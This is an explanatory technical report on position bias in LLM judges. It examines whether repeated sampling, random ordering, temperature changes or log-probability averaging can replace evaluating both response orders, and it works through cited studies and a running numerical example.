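# Can Repeated Sampling or Random Order Replace Position Swapping in LLM Evaluation?

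## What is position bias in an LLM judge, and how do evaluators deal with it?

An LLM judge is a large language model that evaluators prompt to assess other models' responses. In a pairwise comparison, the prompt contains a question, two responses with labels such as "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", and an instruction to name the better one. Developers use such judges to rank chat models, compare versions of a system and label training data, largely because human comparison is slow and expensive. Position bias is the effect that a response's place in the prompt has on the verdict when the content stays the same. A judge with a strong bias towards the first position will pick whichever response comes first, so swapping the two reverses its verdict.

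Each query to the judge, or call, returns one verdict: a win for A, a win for B or, if the prompt allows it, a tie. The presentation order is the order in which the two responses appear in the call. Most pairwise evaluations are run to measure a model's win rate, which is the share of comparisons its responses win over a set of questions, usually with a tie counted as half a win.

Verdicts also vary by chance. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software picks one. At a temperature setting of 1, the software samples from those probabilities unchanged. Lower settings favour the likelier tokens, and at 0 the software always takes the likeliest one. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a paper on judge reliability, therefore treats each call to the judge as a random draw that depends on the question, the two responses,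 the prompt template and the judge's settings, including temperature and response order. Temperature 0 removes most of this randomness, though some reasoning models still give different verdicts on identical calls.

Some providers return log-probabilities along with the text. A log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to a token, so a probability of 0.9 appears as −0.105 and 0.3 as −1.204. An evaluator can use these numbers to measure how strongly the judge favoured each verdict from a single call, as the benchmark AlpacaEval does when it computes win rates.

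### The order gap

Suppose a judge compares two responses to a question and picks response A with probability 0.9 when A comes first and 0.3 when A comes second. The order gap, 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, measures how much the verdict depends on the order. The average over orders, (0.9 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.6, measures how much the judge favours A when both orders have equal weight. The two figures are equal here by coincidence. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, the average would still be 0.6, but the gap would be 0.4.

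The same judge's bias can also be measured by how often the first slot wins. A wins 90% of the time from the first slot, and B wins 70% of the time from that slot. Averaged over both orders, the first slot wins 80% of the time. In general, if the judge gives no ties and the order gap is g, the first slot's share of wins is (1 + g) / 2. A negative gap means the second slot has the advantage.

An evaluator who sees only one order cannot separate the judge's preference from its position bias. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove this in *BayesJudge*, a statistical method for combining human and LLM verdicts, for a simple model in which each pair has a preference strength θ and each judge a position bias β. The log-odds of a win for A (the logarithm of the ratio of A's win probability to B's) are 2θ + 2β with A first and 2θ − 2β with A second. In the running example the log-odds are 2.20 and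 −0.85. A quarter of their sum gives θ ≈ 0.34, and a quarter of their difference gives β ≈ 0.76. The first order alone gives only θ + β ≈ 1.10, which fits a judge with a firm preference for A and no position bias exactly as well as a judge with no preference and a large bias.

If β is set to zero in this model, A wins with probability 0.66, slightly above the plain average of 0.6, because averaging log-odds gives a different result from averaging probabilities. Evaluators estimate the plain average when they count verdicts, and this report uses it as the reference value from here on. Neither figure measures true quality, since a judge with no order gap can still pick the worse response.

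### Where swapping came from

The standard remedy dates from 2023, when developers had just begun to use GPT-4 as a judge. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested a popular prompt, which asked for a score from 1 to 10 for each of two assistants, on 80 questions in both orders. Although the prompt told the judge not to let the order affect its judgment, GPT-4 reached conflicting results on 37 of the 80 questions when it compared the open model Vicuna-13b with ChatGPT, and ChatGPT as judge did so on 66. The order could largely determine the winner, but GPT-4 favored the first position and ChatGPT the second. With GPT-4 as judge, Vicuna won 51.3% of comparisons when its answer came first and 23.8% when it came second. With ChatGPT as judge, those figures were 2.5% and 82.5%.

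To correct for this bias, they scored every pair in both orders and averaged each response's two scores. Adding this step to a prompt that already averaged three sampled explanations raised GPT-4's agreement with the majority of their human annotators from 58.7% to 62.5%, and ChatGPT's from 53.2% to 58.7%. With 80 questions, these gains amount to only a few items, so the conflict counts are the more reliable result.

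In the same year, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) adopted a stricter rule for combining the two calls. A response wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and otherwise the pair counts as a tie. Evaluators still use this kind of rule. For instance, *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) describes a protocol in which GPT-5.1 judges each pair twice at temperature 0, and a win counts only if both orders agree.

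### The procedures and their cost

Swapping doubles the number of calls, which makes alternatives that need fewer calls attractive. The table lists the six procedures evaluators choose between. The last column shows the share of wins A would get on average in the running example. k is any number of repeats.

| Procedure | Calls per pair | Which orders the judge receives | Expected share of wins for A |
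|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed order | 1 | A first | 0.9 |
| One fixed order, repeated | k | A first every time | 0.9 |
| One random order | 1 | A first or second, by a fair coin | 0.6 |
| Several random orders | k | A fresh coin toss for each call | 0.6 |
| Both orders once (swapping) | 2 | A first once, A second once | 0.6 |
| Both orders, repeated | 2k | A first k times, A second k times | 0.6 |

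If the evaluator had fixed the opposite order, the first two rows would read 0.3. Repetition brings the observed share closer to whichever of these numbers applies, but does not change that number.

The four remaining procedures have the same expected value but give different information about a single pair. One call in a random order gives one verdict, so the evaluator can't tell whether A won on merit or because it came first. Several calls in random orders can still be split unevenly between the two orders. Two calls use the same order half the time, and four calls all use the same order one time in eight. Swapping guarantees one call in each order, which is enough to notice a conflict. To estimate the 0.9 and the 0.3 for one pair, the evaluator needs either repeated calls in each order or log-probabilities, which give both figures from one call per order.

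The extra calls can cost little when the judge is cheap. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a test with 650 questions and six answers to each, which gives 15 pairs per question. Judging every pair in both orders takes 19,500 calls, and they put the total cost at under $7 for a cheap commercial model. Dropping one order would have saved about $3.50. The saving becomes substantial when the judge is expensive, the responses are long, or a training run calls the judge continually.

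### How large the bias is in recent judges

The usual measure of position bias is the flip rate under swapping, the share of pairs on which the judge picks a different winner when the order is reversed. Feng and colleagues also count pairs with a tie in one order and a winner in the other. On a sample of 1,120 pairs, they found that Llama3-8B-Instruct gave inconsistent verdicts on 76.2%, Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 44.4% and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite on 25.3%.

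In their full test of thirteen judges, the results depended heavily on the material. In the easy half, six models of very different ability wrote the six answers to each question. In the hard half, a single model wrote all six. Gemini-2.5-Pro, the most consistent judge, was inconsistent on 7.2% of pairs in the easy half and 25.0% in the hard half. The rates were 14.3% and 43.6% for GPT-5-Chat, and 16.4% and 50.2% for GPT-4o-mini. Human annotators reached 14.5% and 33.2% on a sample of the same questions, but different people judged the two orders, so these figures include ordinary disagreement between annotators.

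The developer Lech Mazur (2026) built a benchmark around the hardest kind of pair, two lightly edited versions of the same story. In the first results, from April 2026, the median model flipped on 45% of the pairs for which it gave decisive answers. GPT-5.4 had the highest flip rate, at 66%. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest, at 20%, but it gave usable decisions on only 55% of the pairs.

High rates also occur outside such deliberately close comparisons:

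- On answers containing advertising, eight judges had a mean swap error of 31.4% in *LLMAdBench* (2026), and the best of them had 24.4%.
- On long-form writing, *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) gives 78.7% for GPT-4o-mini on one dataset and 55.6% for GPT-5.2 on another.

These percentages are flip rates, not order gaps, and they shouldn't be read as pure position bias because sampling noise also causes flips. A judge that picked A with probability 0.6 in either order would have no order gap, yet two independent calls would disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). The judge in the running example, with its gap of 0.6, would flip 66% of the time, the same rate as GPT-5.4 on Mazur's stories. The flip rates of an unbiased judge and a severely biased one can therefore differ by only 18 percentage points. This is why *Judging the Judges* (2024) pairs its measure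 of consistency under swapping with two others, one for the direction of the preference and one for stability when the identical call is repeated.

### Which position benefits

The direction of the flips helps to separate noise from position bias. Noise alone would produce about as many flips toward the first slot as toward the second, whereas position bias favours one slot. Zhang and colleagues queried three judges at temperature 0 on 1,000 pairs of news summaries. Claude-Haiku-4.5 chose the second slot in both orders on 794 pairs and the first slot in both orders on one, a split that noise alone could not plausibly produce. GPT-4o-mini chose the second slot twice on 273 pairs and the first slot twice on 27, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was nearly balanced, at 68 and 38 respectively. The fitted β for Claude-Haiku-4.5 was −2.35, which corresponds to odds of about 110 to 1 in favour of the second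 summary when the two are equally good under the model and ties are excluded.

Most of the models on Mazur's benchmark favored the first story instead. On average they picked it 63% of the time, and many also rated it higher, by an average of 0.26 points on a seven-point scale. Mistral Large 3 was the exception and rated the first story lower.

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to doubt that each judge has a fixed direction of bias that an evaluator could measure once and then subtract. In the study, four judges compared summaries of 200 science articles. Each judge saw 1,200 pairs in both orders and could not declare a tie. The test was then repeated with the source article placed after the summaries instead of before them. The table shows the share of pairs on which the judge chose the same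 slot in both orders.

| Judge | Layout | First slot both times | Second slot both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | article first | 52.3% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | summaries first | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | article first | 15.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | summaries first | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | article first | 19.3% | 5.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | summaries first | 11.3% | 12.3% |
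| GPT-4o-mini | article first | 10.7% | 17.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | summaries first | 10.2% | 35.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 completely reversed which slot it favoured when the article moved. In seven of the eight rows, the judge favoured the summary next to the article, which was the first slot when the article came first and the second when it came last. The exception was GPT-4o-mini with the article first. It is probably real, because Zhang and colleagues also put the source text first and found that GPT-4o-mini favoured the second slot. Claude-Haiku-4.5 also breaks the pattern in their data. Judges therefore tend to favour the summary next to the source, but not always, and a correction that an evaluator has measured under one prompt may have the wrong sign under another.

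Some authors report only the net lean, meaning how far the first slot's share of wins departs from one half. Across 21 judges on the MT-Bench questions, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) gives values from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Without ties, a net lean is half the average order gap, so the Qwen figure implies a gap of about 0.38. The reasoning and frontier models generally had smaller leans. The authors had expected three judges to stay below 0.05 because of their reasoning design, but two of them, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, did not. A net lean near zero is weak evidence that a judge is consistent, because a judge that favours the first slot on half of the pairs and the second slot on the other half has a net lean of zero and may still change its verdict very often when the order is swapped.

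Researchers disagree about how much position bias damages an evaluation. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the pairs responsible for most of the measured inconsistency are often the least important for ranking models, because the two responses are so close. Early results from Wang and colleagues fit that view. When GPT-4 compared Vicuna-13b with the much weaker Alpaca-13b, swapping the order of the responses changed its verdict on only 4 of 80 questions. A high flip rate on close pairs may therefore do little harm to a leaderboard of models that differ widely in ability. It may matter more when an evaluator compares two versions of one system or chooses among several answers from a single model, because almost all of those pairs are close.

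## Does asking the same question many times remove position bias?

Repeating a call removes chance variation from the verdict, but the position bias stays if every repeat shows the responses in the same order. In the running example, A's share of wins settles near 0.9 or 0.3, depending on which order the evaluator chose, rather than near 0.6, the average of the two orders.

The reported uncertainty still shrinks as calls are added. The standard error of a share p from k independent calls is √(p(1 − p)/k). For p = 0.9, this is 0.30 for one call, 0.09 for 11 and 0.03 for 100. After 100 calls with A first, a typical 95% confidence interval runs from 0.84 to 0.96. This interval excludes 0.6, and the evaluator can't tell from the data that anything is wrong.

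### Majority votes can make both verdicts firmer

Many evaluators take a majority vote over the repeats instead of averaging them. The table shows the effect in the running example. The last column gives the chance that the two orders produce different winners when the majority vote is taken separately for each order.

| Calls in each order | A wins with A first | B wins with A second | The two orders disagree |
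|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 70.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 78.4% | 76.8% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 83.7% | 83.1% |
| 11 | over 99.9% | 92.2% | 92.2% |

A majority vote over 11 calls almost always picks A in one order and fairly reliably picks B in the other. If the evaluator instead chose the order of each call by coin toss, the majority would pick A 75% of the time, and more often with more calls.

Majority votes over many samples pick different winners in the two orders only when the judge's probabilities of choosing A lie on opposite sides of 0.5. If the judge picked A with probability 0.9 in one order and 0.6 in the other, the vote would favor A in both orders, as would the average of 0.75. Sampling only one order would still misstate A's win share, giving about 0.9 or 0.6 instead of 0.75. Repeated sampling in one order is therefore fairly safe when one response is clearly better, and least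 safe when the two are close in quality.

Expecting more votes to give better verdicts assumes that the judge's errors are independent. If a judge has a 0.7 probability of being right on every item, a majority of 11 independent calls will be right 92% of the time. But if the judge is always right on 70% of items and always wrong on the rest, a majority of 11 calls will be right 70% of the time, the same as a single call. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compares predictions based on independent and correlated errors with the accuracy of juries made up of copies of one judge. Predictions that assumed independence were off by a median of 0.078 on one benchmark and 0.093 on another, while those that allowed for correlated errors were off by 0.008 and 0.004.

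Asking the same question repeatedly can add little. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) found this in a task other than judging, where language models predicted the votes of individual people. Claude predicted the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of people, and the error for the worst-served group was statistically indistinguishable between one run and five. Position bias is also an error that repeats share when they all use the same order.

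### A stable judge can still be inconsistent

*Judging the Judges* measures repetition stability and position consistency separately, across 15 judges and more than 150,000 evaluations. Repetition stability is the share of calls that returned the most common verdict when a judge received the same prompt three times at temperature 1, averaged over prompts. Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge picked the same response in both orders. The evaluations used MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, and DevBench, a set of software design tasks.

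Most judges scored above 0.85 on stability, but this is less impressive than it sounds, because a fair coin would average 0.75 with three repeats and two possible verdicts. Two identical calls disagree at a rate of at most 2 × (1 − stability). The table compares this limit with the rate of disagreement after a swap, for judges with no recorded errors.

| Judge | Benchmark | Stability | Consistency | Identical calls disagree, at most | Swapped calls disagree |
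|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | MT-Bench | 1.00 | 0.76 | about 0% | 24% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | MT-Bench | 0.96 | 0.82 | 8% | 18% |
| o1-mini | MT-Bench | 0.90 | 0.76 | 20% | 24% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | DevBench | 0.90 | 0.23 | 20% | 77% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | MT-Bench | 0.95 | 0.79 | 10% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | DevBench | 0.98 | 0.12 | 4% | 88% |

Llama-4-Scout on DevBench is the extreme case, because it almost never changed its answer to an identical prompt but reversed its verdict on 88% of pairs after a swap, nearly always in favour of the second slot. An evaluator who checked only its stability would have rated it among the most reliable judges in the study. GPT-4o shows a weaker form of this pattern on MT-Bench, where repeating the prompt would have changed almost nothing but a quarter of the verdicts depended on the order. For o1-mini, sampling noise could account for most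 of the disagreement, so repeats would help more. The stability scores come from a smaller sample of questions than the consistency scores, so small differences between the last two columns mean little. Separating order effects from noise properly requires paired swapped calls.

Before the main experiment in *Language Model Council* (2024), Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues asked 20 judges to compare three responses to one personal dilemma, with ten calls per pair in each order. Half of the ten used a trivially reworded prompt. At temperature 0, 13 of the 20 judges gave the same rating on every repeat within an order. Seven of those 13 were also fully consistent when the order was swapped, but the other six were consistent only 50% of the time. More calls in the same order could not have revealed or reduced this inconsistency, because these six judges never varied within an order.

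By contrast, GPT-4-Turbo's answers varied on 7.5% of repeats, but only between a strong and a slight preference for the same response.

One dilemma is weak evidence for rating a judge. In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues used 100 dilemmas, still at temperature 0, with one call in each order. Average consistency was 49.2%. Qwen-1.5-32B, which had been perfectly consistent in the trial, fell to 23.5% and chose the first slot in both orders on about three quarters of pairs.

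### How many calls a stable verdict needs

*The Coin Flip Judge?* gives a figure of 11 calls, which evaluators might take as a rule. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared two good responses to each of 29 tasks, 50 times per task at temperature 1. The paper's "flip rate" is the share of the 50 calls that went against the most common verdict. "Dissent rate" is a clearer name, because it doesn't compare the two orders. The rate averaged 13.6%, but the medians for the two judges were only 4% and 6%. For each judge, eight tasks exceeded 20%.

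The author tested how many calls were enough by drawing smaller sets from the 50 and checking how often their majority matched that of all 50. A single call matched 86.6% of the time, a majority of three about 90%, and a majority of 11 about 95%. On the 15 tasks where calls disagreed most, it took 15 calls to reach 90%, and even 50 fell short of 95%. The abstract gives 15 as the number of calls needed for 95%, which makes the hard tasks look much easier than they were.

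The paper describes these as repeated identical evaluations, but its protocol randomised the order from one call to the next. The dissent rate therefore mixes sampling noise with order effects. In the running example, long-run dissent would be 10% with A always first, 30% with A always second and 40% with random order. Even a deterministic judge that always picked the first response would show about 44% dissent over 50 random-order calls. GPT-4o-mini had a dissent rate of 44% or 46% on four tasks. Those rates could reflect nearly random choices or almost pure position bias, and the published counts are not enough to distinguish the two.

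The position result has a further problem. GPT-4o-mini gave "A" the majority on 21 of the 29 tasks, which the paper presents as a bias towards the first response. Its table defines A as the response shown first, but elsewhere Response A is the one written by GPT-4o-mini and Response B the one by GPT-4o. The choice of meaning changes both headline results:

- If A means the first slot, 21 out of 29 is evidence of position bias. But a judge that always preferred the same response would then show about 44% dissent, simply because that response kept changing slots, so the 13.6% would not measure instability.
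- If A means GPT-4o-mini's response, the dissent rate makes sense, but the 21 majorities show that the judge tended to prefer responses from its own model. Random order would have largely balanced out any preference for a slot.

The unanimous verdicts probably reflect a preference for one response rather than one slot. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on 11 tasks, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 14, including a few unanimous wins for B. If slot preference explained these results, it would have to favor the first slot every time on some tasks and the second every time on others. According to the paper, a preference for the judge's own model might explain part of the result.

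Whichever meaning is right, the 11-call figure measures precision, because it compares the judge with its own 50-call majority, which can be wrong. On task 28, GPT-4o-mini chose A in all 50 calls and GPT-4.1-mini chose B in 90% of them. Eleven calls would reproduce either verdict almost every time. Across all tasks, the judges' majorities agreed on 22 of 29, and a reworded prompt changed the majority in 5 of 20 tests. The figure also comes from calls in random order. With a fixed order, a judge that always picked the first slot would match its own 50-call verdict after a single call.

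### What temperature changes

Lowering the temperature is the other common way to get steadier verdicts. *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Sleem and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability of verdict i as proportional to exp(aᵢ/T), where aᵢ is the model's raw score for that verdict and T is the temperature. Dividing all scores by T changes how far apart the probabilities are, but not which verdict is most likely.

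The scores themselves depend on the order, and temperature does nothing about that. If the running example describes the judge at temperature 1, the formula gives these values at other settings:

| Temperature | A wins with A first | A wins with A second | Order gap | Flip rate under swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 55% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 66% |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 84% |
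| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

In this case, lowering the temperature widens the gap between the two orders. Temperature 0 has the same effect as taking a majority vote over unlimited samples in each order, because both always return the more likely verdict. For the pair with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, temperature 0 would close the gap instead. So whether a lower temperature raises or reduces a judge's flip rate depends on the mix of pairs.

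Asking the same question many times has mostly left position bias unchanged in experiments. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests bias from the order of the score options in a grading rubric, and finds it flat at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 for all six judges. Feng and colleagues also saw little change in inconsistency under swapping when they varied the temperature. They then ran two Qwen judges through the whole test ten times, and the standard deviations of the inconsistency rate were only 0.15 and 0.26 percentage points. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks because each run averages over 9,750 pairs, so the overall rate can be very stable even if individual verdicts are not. A judge that tossed a coin for every verdict would also have an inconsistency rate near 50% in each run, give or take half a point.

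Li and colleagues left position bias out of their experiments, but their results show how much repeatability can differ from accuracy. They ran 500 questions ten times at each of six temperatures. The table gives the results for pairwise comparison on the 350 questions with human labels, with a prompt that asked only for the verdict.

| Judge | Temperature | Adjacent repeats agree | Agreement with human label |
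|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.01 | 98% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 1.0 | 96% | 62% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.0 | 84% | 59% |
| Gemma-3-27b | 0.01 | 100% | 59% |
| Gemma-3-27b | 1.0 | 99% | 59% |
| Gemma-3-27b | 3.0 | 93% | 58% |

Gemma at temperature 0.01 was almost perfectly repeatable but still differed from the human label on four in ten pairs. Scores for single responses show a similar pattern. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 items five times at each of three temperatures. The typical spread of an item's scores grew from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, but the correlation between the average scores and the intended ranking stayed at about 0.88.

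The formula describes a judge that gives its verdict immediately. If the judge writes out its reasoning first, temperature affects every token of that reasoning, and an early difference can lead to a different argument and a different winner. When Li and colleagues asked Qwen for reasons, its agreement between repeats at temperature 1 fell from 96% to 90%.

### Why temperature 0 can still give different answers

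Identical calls at temperature 0 should give identical text, but sometimes they don't. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so doing the same sums in a different order can give slightly different results. The order may change from one call to the next when a provider processes many requests together. These small differences can change the verdict when two verdicts are almost equally likely. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), a study of safety judges, finds that such variation can reverse which response a judge prefers, but notes that these reversals may be harmless because they tend to occur when the judge has almost no preference.

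*Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examined a safety-testing tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute in which a model grades answers as pass or fail. The tool did not set a temperature, so the provider applied its default of 1.0, and up to about half of 20 identical runs disagreed on some borderline items. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the disagreement, but the verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items still varied, even when Tamba forced the model to consider only the most likely token.

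However, variation at temperature 0 is not always rounding noise. *The Coin Flip Judge?* repeated its comparisons ten times at this setting. Dissent fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, which still varied on seven of the 29 tasks. The paper attributes this to the provider's systems, but this run seems to have kept the random order. If so, even a fully deterministic judge would change its verdict on any pair where the order decided the winner, producing about 38% dissent on those pairs over ten calls. The seven tasks averaged about 33%, so order effects are at least as plausible an explanation. Ten more calls per task with the order held fixed would distinguish between the two.

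Tamba notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer have a temperature setting, so evaluators who use them as judges have to measure the variation between calls because they can't turn it off.

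## How do a judge's log-probabilities become preferences and binary labels?

A short calculation turns the log-probabilities from a single call into a soft preference, a number from 0 to 1 that shows how strongly the judge favoured A. The evaluator can keep that number or convert it into a win, loss or tie label. When the evaluator combines the results from two orders, the outcome can depend on whether they average before or after converting to labels.

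### From two tokens to one number

The calculation is simplest when the verdict is a single token, as in AlpacaEval 2.0. Its prompt, which Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) reproduce in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, labels the first response "m" and the second "M" and instructs the judge to answer with only "m" or "M".

Suppose response A comes first, and the judge puts a probability of 0.72 on "m", 0.08 on "M" and 0.20 on everything else it might write, such as a quotation mark. The log-probabilities of the two verdicts are −0.329 and −2.526. The evaluator applies the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each log-probability and divides each result by their sum:

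soft preference for "m" = exp(−0.329) / (exp(−0.329) + exp(−2.526)) = 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.9

The preference depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities, so the other tokens don't affect it. In the running example, the difference with A first is 2.20, which is the log-odds of a win for A.

When the evaluator swaps the responses, A becomes "M". If the judge now puts 0.63 on "m" and 0.27 on "M", the soft preference is 0.7 for "m" and therefore 0.3 for A. An evaluator can easily forget to translate the label back into a response, and would then average 0.9 and 0.7 to get 0.8, which is the average preference for the first slot, not for A.

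Leaving out the other tokens can also hide that a judge would almost never return a valid verdict. Probabilities of 0.009 and 0.001 give a soft preference of 0.9 too. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, guard against this when the output format does not fix the verdict's position. They read the verdict at the last token position where the possible verdicts together have more than half of the probability, and record a tie if no position qualifies.

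A soft preference of 0.9 means the judge would pick A in 90% of valid calls at temperature 1. It does not mean there is a 90% chance that A is better, or that 90% of people would prefer it. Wang, Zhang and Choi used 961 comparisons from MT-Bench to test whether the judge was less certain on pairs that divided human annotators. When GPT-4o picked a winner, the rank correlation between its uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement was only 0.27, or 0.19 if it explained itself first. For the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was about zero.

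### How AlpacaEval 2.0 computes a win rate

AlpacaEval 2.0 compares each model with a fixed reference model, GPT-4 Turbo, which is also the judge. According to the *AlpacaEval* page on PyPI, the Python package index, the procedure works as follows:

1. For each of 805 instructions, the software pairs the evaluated model's response with the reference response. If the two are identical, each gets half a win.
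2. The software puts the two responses in a random order.
3. The judge returns one token, and the software converts the log-probabilities into a soft preference.
4. The software undoes the random order and stores the preference on a scale from 1 to 2, where 2 is a certain win for the evaluated model. A soft preference of 0.9 becomes 1.9.
5. The win rate is the average of these numbers minus 1.

The developers call the result a weighted win rate because a narrow preference counts less than a firm one. Soft preferences of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.55 on three instructions average to a win rate of 58%. Binary labels would give two wins out of three, or 67%.

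The software derives the seed for the random order from the instruction, so all evaluated models get the same order on the same instruction. This makes results reproducible, but it also means that rerunning the benchmark does not produce new orders.

The documentation contains a mistake that matters to anyone using the stored annotations. It describes the preference minus 1 as the probability that "output_1" wins, but on the documented scale, values near 2 favour "output_2", the evaluated model's response.

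The first version of AlpacaEval asked GPT-4 to rank the two responses at temperature 0 and stored only the winner. The developers later had the judge output a single token to save time and money, and used log-probabilities to get a continuous preference. To their surprise, the two changes also weakened the judge's preference for longer responses. Since March 2024, AlpacaEval has also corrected its default result for length, using a logistic regression to predict what the preference would have been if both responses had been equally long.

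*What is AlpacaEval?*, a guide from the software vendor Klu, dates the leaderboard's last update to 27 December 2024, so the leaderboard includes no frontier models from 2025 or 2026. The maintainers added GPT-4.1 as an optional judge in August 2025, but its scores are not comparable with the published ones, which came from a different judge. The procedure is still relevant because Xu and colleagues built their comparison of random order and swapping on it.

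### Averaging before or after the cut

The simplest way to turn a soft preference for A into a label is to count values above 0.5 as a win for A and values below 0.5 as a loss. The table applies this cutoff at different stages of the running example, where the soft preference for A is 0.9 when A comes first and 0.3 when A comes second. The last column shows A's win rate over many pairs with these same values.

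| What the evaluator does | Result for one pair | Win rate over many such pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Averages both orders | 0.6 | 60% |
| Averages both orders, then cuts | win | 100% |
| Cuts each order, then averages | one win and one loss, so a tie | 50% |
| Keeps the soft preference from one random order | 0.9 or 0.3 | 60% |
| Cuts the soft preference from one random order | win or loss | 50% |
| Samples a verdict in one random order | win or loss | 60% |

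The same judge and the same responses can therefore produce a win rate of 50%, 60% or 100%. The last two rows estimate different quantities, even though they look alike for a single pair. A cut, like a judge at temperature 0, always produces a win when A comes first, whereas a sampled verdict produces one only 90% of the time.

As with majority votes, applying the 0.5 cutoff before averaging rather than after matters only when the two orders fall on opposite sides of 0.5. In the running example, A's scores of 0.9 in one order and 0.3 in the other average to 0.6, so A wins. Applying the cutoff first discards how far each score is from 0.5 and leaves one verdict for A and one against, with equal weight.

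Averaging first makes sense if the first slot gets the same advantage in both orders, because the advantage then cancels out, leaving the judge's preference between the responses. With two orders, averaging log-odds instead of probabilities would give the same label, because the two averages, expressed as probabilities, always fall on the same side of 0.5.

The drawback is that a small difference between two strong, opposite preferences can decide the winner. Soft preferences of 0.95 and 0.10 average to 0.525, a win for A, while 0.95 and 0.04 average to 0.495, a loss. Both labels look equally firm, and neither shows that the judge contradicted itself, whereas a tie at least preserves that information.

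### How much averaging first helps

Wang, Zhang and Choi measured the effect on accuracy using response pairs in which the better response was known. These were the 2,985 pairs in RewardBench and the 1,132 pairs in MT-Bench on which the human judges were unanimous. The LLM judge saw each pair in both orders and could choose either response or a tie. A correct winner earned one point and a tie half a point.

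The table compares three ways of combining the orders. "Verdicts first" takes the likeliest verdict in each order and then combines the two. "Probabilities first" averages the probabilities over the orders and then takes the likeliest verdict. "Mean" assigns a number to each verdict and averages these numbers, weighted by probability, without picking a single verdict. GPT-4o answered directly, while Llama explained its choice first.

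| Judge | Benchmark | Verdicts first | Probabilities first | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench | 56.7% | 73.1% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MT-Bench | 57.5% | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | RewardBench | 89.3% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | MT-Bench | 84.9% | 85.2% | 85.4% |

For Llama, combining the probabilities from the two orders before converting them to a binary label raised accuracy by 16 to 21 percentage points. The gain must come from pairs where the two orders gave different verdicts, because the timing of the conversion makes no difference when they agree. Even where position changed this judge's verdict, the strength of the two verdicts still indicated which response was better. GPT-4o gained at most one point, so an evaluator with a strong judge loses little accuracy by converting each order's probability to a label first.

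Higher accuracy did not mean better probability estimates. Under squared error, a confident mistake counts as 1 and a tie counts as 0.25 when there is a definite winner. Naming a winner on a conflicting pair therefore reduces this error only if the choice is right more than 75% of the time. For GPT-4o on MT-Bench, averaging the probabilities before choosing a winner raised the error from 0.142 to 0.154, although accuracy improved slightly. Keeping the mean as a soft preference reduced it to 0.097. Evaluators should keep the mean unless they have to name a winner, in which case they should average the probabilities before choosing.

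The study's main result is that the mean was more accurate than the likeliest verdict in 92 of 120 cases, which cover four judges, three types of prompt and five sets of items, with and without reasoning. But in the cases where the judge picked a winner, the authors combined the orders before taking the mean and after taking the likeliest verdict. The table separates the effect of this timing from the effect of using the mean, and shows that the timing accounts for most of the advantage in this setting.

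The mean has a clearer advantage when a judge scores one response at a time, so position has no effect. A judge that puts 0.6 on a score of 4 and 0.4 on a score of 5 has the same most likely score as one that puts 0.6 on 4 and 0.4 on 3, but the means are 4.4 and 3.6. *TrustJudge* (2025) formally proves that the most likely score can lose such differences while the mean preserves them. In Wang, Zhang and Choi's data, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs, and on those pairs the mean earned 72% of the available points. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that soft scores usually outperformed hard ones.

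### What a tie band changes

Soft preferences almost never equal exactly 0.5, so a simple cut at 0.5 produces almost no ties. Xu and colleagues therefore count any preference from 0.475 to 0.525 as a tie. At the edges of this narrow band, the judge favours one response by odds of about 1.1 to 1.

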